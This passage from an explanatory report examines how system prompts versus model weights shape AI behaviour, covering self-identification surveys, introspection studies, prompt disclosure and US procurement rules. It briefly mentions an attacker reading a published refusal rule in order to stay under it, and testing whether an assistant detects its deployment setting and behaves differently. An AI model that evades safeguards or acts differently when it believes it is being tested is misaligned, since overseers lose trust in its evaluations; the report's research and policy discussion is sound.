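Anthropic's description of its models in the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September doesn't mention the suspension, so in the app, Opus 5 may give a better account of what happened to Fable 5 than Fable 5.1 does. A researcher who compared the two might wrongly credit Opus 5 with better knowledge of its own model family.

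### Mistaken identity when no prompt names the model

Models often misname themselves when their input doesn't contain the right name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports this in seven of 27 models. It also cites cases in which GPT-4, accessed through the API, called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, covered 102 models with no system prompt. Each model received 56 messages, including greetings and questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third of the models identified as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 did so 39% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in answer to one question and DeepSeek in answer to another, so its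 trained identity seems to hold across the English questions but not the Chinese ones.

A larger survey from later in 2026, *who do llms self identify as*, tested 190 models without a system prompt. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The 60% figure depends heavily on how many questions each model is asked, so the rate per answer is a better measure.

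A wrong name is weak evidence that one company copied another's model. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of the confused models and found them too different for direct reuse, so they attributed the wrong names to hallucination. A model could still have been trained on some of another model's replies, which could transfer a name without making the two models similar overall. The March survey describes this as possible for some models, but also notes that training data contains many conversations with ChatGPT. A model trained on few examples of its own name may give the name most common in its training data.

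Hidden prompts can distort these surveys too. The March survey excluded 25 models because every available provider on OpenRouter added hidden text. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) also used OpenRouter, and its 16 models included some from families that the survey had excluded. It tested identity indirectly, through puzzles and stories, mostly with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Individual models directly claimed a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, and newer versions of the same model tended to do better. Better training could explain the low rates, but so could a hidden line giving the model's name. The default identity lines in some chat templates can have the same effect.

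Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests a line that developers can add to the prompt if they want Claude to identify itself correctly. The line states that the assistant is Claude and gives the model's version. Without it, a correct "I'm Claude" with the wrong version number could be a failure of recall rather than a sign that the provider has substituted another model. ihssmaheel reported this kind of mismatch in Antigravity in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*. Someone who replied gave much the same explanation and added that their own setup had answered "I'm Antigravity."

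### Four conditions for one question

To tell whether a model is reading a fact about itself from the input or recalling it, a researcher can change where the fact appears and whether it is true. Suppose a company has a model called Birch 4. The researcher asks it "Which model are you?" through the API in 100 new conversations under each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, the input contains the false name Cedar 2.

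| What the model does | "Birch 4" in system prompt | No name | "Cedar 2" in system prompt | "Cedar 2" in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the name | 100% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Recalls it and keeps to it | 100% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Recalls it but follows the system prompt | 100% | 97% | 2% | 95% |
| Recalls it but accepts any name | 100% | 97% | 2% | 3% |

The percentages are invented and show how often the model answers "Birch 4". Every row has the same result when the system prompt contains the true name, so a test in the company's app could not distinguish these cases. Removing the name shows whether the model can recall it. But a model that can recall its name may still give a different one if the prompt contains it, so a prompt with a false name is needed to find out whether the model answers from the prompt or from what it recalls.

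Putting the false name in the user's message shows whether the model treats the system prompt as more reliable than the user. The true name would be less informative there. In the March survey, Qwen3.5 Plus claimed to be a Google model, then agreed immediately when the tester told it its real name, but it might have agreed just as readily to a false one.

None of these patterns is evidence of self-access, because reading, recall and deference can explain them all. The model may also answer "Cedar 2" because it takes the false name as a persona prompt, an instruction to play that role. To check, the researcher can tell the model to point out any errors in its system prompt. If it then answers "Birch 4", it had the right name available and was playing the role.

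An identity line can also change behavior unrelated to names, as may have happened when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. Researchers measuring such behavior should therefore use the same identity line in every test.

Removing a fact from a real prompt takes more than deleting one sentence. In the Opus 5 prompt, the model's name also appears in the list of current models and in the passage about questions redirected from Fable. Even if the researcher deletes the stated cutoff and the current date, the suspension notice still implies that the training data ended before 9 June and that the conversation is taking place after 1 July. It is easier to start with a short prompt and add one fact at a time.

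Another check is to give the same prompt to a different model and ask it about the first one. If the second model answers just as well, the prompt contained enough information to answer the question.

### Asking about properties that no prompt mentions

The best questions for testing self-access concern properties that neither the prompt nor public documents describe. Some questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024, come closer to this standard than others. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models had to report facts about themselves, recognize their own writing, identify the setting in which they were running, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. A prompt like Claude's would supply many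 of the facts and describe much of the setting. It would help less with recognizing the model's own writing, although a model could still use general knowledge of AI writing. Someone using the dataset today should report the scores for these tasks separately, along with the full system prompt.

#### Models that describe their training

In 2025 researchers found a way to create facts that a model could not read about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their attitude when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites another case, in which a model trained on insecure code said that the code it wrote was insecure.

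In these experiments, the behavior came from training, not from a description in the prompt. The training examples showed the behavior without naming it, so the models had no self-description to recall either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that the models must have used privileged access to their own internals. A weaker explanation is that training on risky choices made words about risk more likely in any answer. Asking the model to describe someone else's attitude to risk would help distinguish between these explanations.

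Plunkett and colleagues made that explanation less plausible by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give randomly generated weights to the features of a decision. For example, a model might learn to count an apartment's rent three times as heavily as its light. A model can't infer these random numbers from general knowledge about apartments or language models. The models still reported their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

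*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a model's weights is enough to produce this ability, but that the ability is specific to a domain. A model that can describe its attitude to risk may therefore be no better at describing its politics. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable without training and describes a way to train models to report behavior they have learned. It does not establish whether the trained reports depend on privileged access.

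#### Predicting one's own behavior

Zeng and colleagues tested self-knowledge by asking models to predict their own behavior. They measured how a model responded to a prompt before and after they edited it, and asked the model in a separate conversation whether the edit would change the result. The query included the edited text, so the model could use clues in the wording, but it couldn't read the outcome anywhere.

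In one arithmetic problem, a misleading sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. In a coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use certain built-in functions, but it used any of them in only one of five attempts. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

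Raw accuracy can be misleading in these tests. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on the overall distribution of the model's behavior. Current models do better than this rule but could still improve a lot.

A model that correctly predicts its own behavior could still be relying on general knowledge of language models. To test for this, researchers can ask a second model to predict the first one's behavior. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted themselves better than other models did, even after the others had trained on records of that behavior. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, although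 in a comparison of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models did have an advantage in predicting their own behavior.

Qwen's success doesn't prove that Llama lacks self-access, because Qwen may simply be better at prediction in general. One way to allow for this is to test both models on both targets. Let $S_{ab}$ be model $a$'s score when it predicts model $b$, with $L$ for Llama and $Q$ for Qwen. The average advantage of predicting oneself is

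$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{LL} - S_{QL}) + (S_{QQ} - S_{LQ})\big].$$

In an invented example, Llama scores 0.10 on both targets, while Qwen scores 0.15 on Llama and 0.25 on itself. Qwen predicts Llama better than Llama predicts itself, but $A$ is still $\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.05 + 0.15) = 0.05$. If Qwen were better by the same amount on both targets, $A$ would be zero. A positive $A$ only suggests self-knowledge, because a model may also have seen more text by or about itself in training. Both models would need the same system prompt, since describing Qwen's habits in Qwen's prompt alone would also raise $A$.

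### When reading the prompt is the right ability to test

One objection is that these controls remove an ability that matters. People who learn the date from a calendar still know the date, and an assistant that finds the right fact in its prompt and uses it sensibly is doing something useful. Opus 5, for example, has to compare its cutoff with the current date to judge what it may have missed.

The objection is right when the question is about the deployed product. A customer who asks which model is answering needs the correct name, whatever its source. A company checking whether its assistant handles dates correctly should test it with the full default prompt. Safety tests of whether a deployed assistant could work out where it is running, and behave differently as a result, should also use the full prompt, because removing facts that the assistant will have in use could make it look less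 aware of its situation than it is.

The objection fails when a researcher wants to know what training put into the weights, or whether a model can observe its own tendencies. It also fails when someone uses a model's self-description as evidence of its goals, because a system prompt can lead a model to invent goals, as in the auditing experiment described earlier.

Many tests can report results both with and without the identifying facts in the prompt. If an assistant names itself correctly in 98% of conversations with its default prompt and 40% without those facts, the company can give customers the 98% figure, but a developer who plans to use the same model with a different prompt needs the 40% figure.

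## What disclosure and access would let outsiders separate prompt from model?

Outsiders would learn most from research access to the consumer product itself, with a way to switch off or edit its system prompt. Publishing prompts is easier for companies but would let outsiders answer only narrower questions.

### What each remedy could answer

In a hypothetical example, an assistant opens with praise in 40% of its replies in February and 70% in March. Outsiders want to know whether a new prompt or new weights caused the rise.

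If the company publishes only its core prompt, outsiders can check whether it contains an instruction to give praise. They can test a line such as "Be encouraging" through the API, with and without the rest of the published text. If they find no such line, the prompt could still be causing the praise, because the instruction may be in an unpublished block.

Publishing every block would close that gap if the company also gave the date of each change and the conditions under which the product uses each block. If no text changed between February and March, a prompt edit can't explain the rise. If one block changed on 4 March and praise became more common that day, the edit is a likely cause, unless the company switched checkpoints at the same time. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues propose change logs that also record who made each change, why, and what effect they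 expected. A stated reason would help outsiders tell a corrective instruction from a legal precaution.

A published prompt is useful only if the product runs on it, and xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on a line that was missing from its public files. One partial check is a hash, a short code calculated from a text that changes if even one character of the text changes. The company could show the prompt's hash in each conversation, leaving out text that varies, such as the date, and users could compare it with the hash of the published version. A match wouldn't prove that the company's servers gave the model that text, so an independent inspector would have to examine the software that assembles the prompt and confirm that the product uses that software.

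If the company names the exact checkpoint behind each reply, outsiders can see whether the weights changed in March. If it also keeps the old checkpoint available, they can test it again.

Research access would allow a direct experiment. With both prompts and both checkpoints, and the same tools and filters as the app, researchers could run all four combinations:

| Replies that open with praise (invented) | February prompt | March prompt |
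|---|---|---|
| February checkpoint | 40% | 45% |
| March checkpoint | 65% | 70% |

Here the new weights account for 25 points of the rise and the new prompt for 5. In the notation used earlier for comparing apps with APIs, the effect of the prompt is

$$Y(s_{\text{March}}, \theta, r_{\text{app}}) - Y(s_{\text{February}}, \theta, r_{\text{app}}).$$

Unlike in a comparison of an app with an API, only the prompt differs between the two terms.

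This experiment still can't show why the new weights produce more praise. The company might have trained the model to behave as it did under an earlier prompt, and outsiders could confirm that only from the company's training records.

### When several companies add instructions

A travel app may run on one company's platform and another company's model, and all three companies may add instructions. In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues point out that sometimes no company in such a chain is well placed to know all of them. The model's maker may not know what the app is for, and the app's developer may not know the model's limitations. Suppliers can also encourage secrecy. Microsoft suggested that developers using its Azure OpenAI Service instruct the model to decline requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

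This can mislead the companies themselves. Suppose the travel app recommends expensive hotels in 60% of its replies. The developer deletes its own line about partner hotels, and the rate falls only to 50%. The developer might blame the rest on the model's training, but the platform's prompt could contain a similar line. The developer can't check, because it can edit only its own text.

Each company could give its text to the same auditor, who wouldn't have to show it to the other two. That would be better than publishing the model maker's prompt, which wouldn't solve this problem. Neumann and colleagues argue that AI audits should include system prompts, and later recommended keeping a record of which organization added what, and when. With that record, an auditor could remove one company's text at a time and measure the effect.

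### What users want to know

*Who Controls the Conversation?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026, examines what system prompts contain and what users want to know about them. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 prompts from official sources and popular public collections. Most were for custom, single-purpose chatbots. The researchers sorted the instructions into seven topics: the AI's role, its capabilities, communication style, safety and legal compliance, deployment and operation, values, and response quality.

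They then surveyed 109 English speakers. Participants saw examples from real prompts, rated the benefits and risks, and said whether, when and in what form they wanted to see such instructions. About 43% already knew that system prompts existed, 45% suspected it, and 12% were unaware.

About 68% of participants definitely wanted transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when an assistant gives medical or legal advice or refuses a harmless request. The other 11% didn't want it at all. The most common reasons for wanting it were to trust the system and to learn what it can and cannot do. When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks of system prompts, they gave the most, 16.4 on average, to biased worldviews.

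Participants most often wanted the information at first use (60%), after a system update (55%) and in the settings (55%). The complete prompt was the most popular format, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. The preferred format depended on the moment, with the complete text getting 47% of choices in the settings and a summary getting 39% at the start of a new chat. Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions.

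The survey is better evidence that few users oppose disclosure than that many would read a long prompt. Participants learned about system prompts just before giving their views, and ticking a box took little effort. They were also fairly experienced with AI, since 44% used it at least once a day.

Users and researchers also need different things. Participants least wanted to see deployment and operation, which drew 8% of the choices. This topic covers the available tools and the current time, which a researcher needs to reproduce a product's behavior. A summary such as "This assistant puts safety and accuracy first" might satisfy a user, but a researcher can't test the effect of a sentence without its exact wording.

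Neumann and colleagues suggest disclosure in tiers, with a short guide for everyone and full details in the settings. They also propose "prompt cards" that would explain which instructions each company in the chain has added, why, and whom those instructions serve.

### What US purchasing rules require

US federal agencies can ask about system prompts when they buy AI products, but the purchasing rules create no general duty to publish them.

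*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order told the White House budget office to let vendors be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Neumann and colleagues mention government mandates for vendors to disclose system prompts, but this order makes disclosing them only one way to comply.

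The budget office's director set out the details that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things from vendors:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

System prompts are not on this list, but an agency that wants more assurance may ask about them, particularly about instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It may also ask a vendor that didn't develop the model about any prompts the vendor has added. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

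At least one department, the Department of Energy, has gone further. A contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors, on request, to provide enough information to describe the system prompts that materially affect a model's behavior. A contractor might satisfy this requirement with a description instead of the prompt's text. The clause also requires advance notice of important changes to safety policies and content moderation, but it doesn't list system prompts among the changes that need notice. It binds subcontractors at every level but excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's laboratories.

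The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, focused on what prompts may contain. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* says the June 2026 draft listed system prompts among the ways a contractor might introduce prohibited content. The draft would also let the government run unannounced automated tests with its own benchmarks. Surprise tests make it harder for a contractor to adjust a prompt to the questions. But they measure the prompt and the model together, so a biased result wouldn't show which was responsible.

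GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. When compliance depends on how a model is configured and deployed, the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply.

Under all these rules, contractors answer to a government customer. The rules give researchers outside government no right to see the text, and they don't cover products that companies sell only to the public. They also don't determine what obligations a company may have under EU or state law.

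### Reasons for secrecy

Publishing a safeguard can make it easier to evade. If a prompt told the model to refuse after three suspicious questions, an attacker who read it would stop at two. In the CHI survey, 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid argument against disclosure and 57% accepted the potential for misuse, although most still wanted some transparency.

This argument is much weaker for instructions about tone, politics or product facts. A company could publish those and mark each place where it withheld a safeguard, giving the topic and length of the missing text. Researchers would then know what their copy lacked, which they can't learn from an extracted prompt.

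Companies may also regard prompts as trade secrets, since a competitor could copy months of work in seconds. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* lists trade secret protections among the features of the June draft. But the executive order names system prompts as something vendors can disclose and model weights as something agencies should avoid demanding, which suggests its drafters considered prompts less sensitive than weights.

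Confidential disclosure to an auditor would largely answer both objections. The auditor could remove one section of the prompt at a time and publish the results without quoting the text. The auditor might report, for example, that removing the section on politics raised the share of political questions the assistant answered from 55% to 80%. The public would have to trust the auditor, so a second auditor should repeat the test with different questions. Publishing the hash of the tested prompt would let people check later whether the company was still using that version.

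When a product adds each user's saved memories and settings to the prompt, no single text applies to everyone, and publishing one person's full prompt could reveal private information. The company could publish the fixed blocks and the rules for combining them, and let users download the prompts from their own conversations. Researchers could then create test accounts with invented profiles and see exactly how the profiles changed the prompt.

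Testing would still be necessary even with full disclosure, since models don't always follow their prompts. Neumann and colleagues add that developers and users may understand words such as "fair" and "neutral" differently. Two models could receive the same published instruction to be neutral and still treat a political question quite differently.

### What a research paper should report

Researchers can improve their own reporting without waiting for companies. A paper should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, or at least to see which conditions they can't match:

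| What to report | Example entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Access route | The maker's own API, not a reseller |
| Exact model identifier | birch-4-2026-10-02 |
| System prompt | None; system message omitted |
| Chat template | Not visible; the provider may add text |
| Dates | 3–5 November 2026 |
| Tools | Web search and memory off |
| Settings | Temperature 1, medium reasoning effort, limit of 2,000 tokens |
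| Replies | 50 per question, each in a new conversation |

Researchers who use a system prompt should print all of it, because a description such as "a standard assistant prompt" could cover many different texts. For an open-weight model, they should also publish the template file or the exact token sequence. If they can't see whether the provider added a prompt, "not visible" is more informative than a blank, which a reader might take to mean that the provider added nothing.

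The record should also include the user's messages. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums of money would feel. All conditions used the same system prompt, and the supplement reproduces the prompts word for word. With two of the models, the researchers compared asking about each sum in a separate prompt with asking about all of them together.

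They summarized the ratings with an exponent that is 1 if ratings rise in proportion to the money and close to 0 if the amount hardly matters. The exponent was about 0.16 to 0.20 when the models rated each sum separately and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated the sums together. Someone who knew only the model and its system prompt could not have explained that difference.

Researchers testing a consumer app should also record the subscription, the country, the account's settings and whether the conversation was new. They should save the company's published prompt on the day of the test, since the company may soon revise it.
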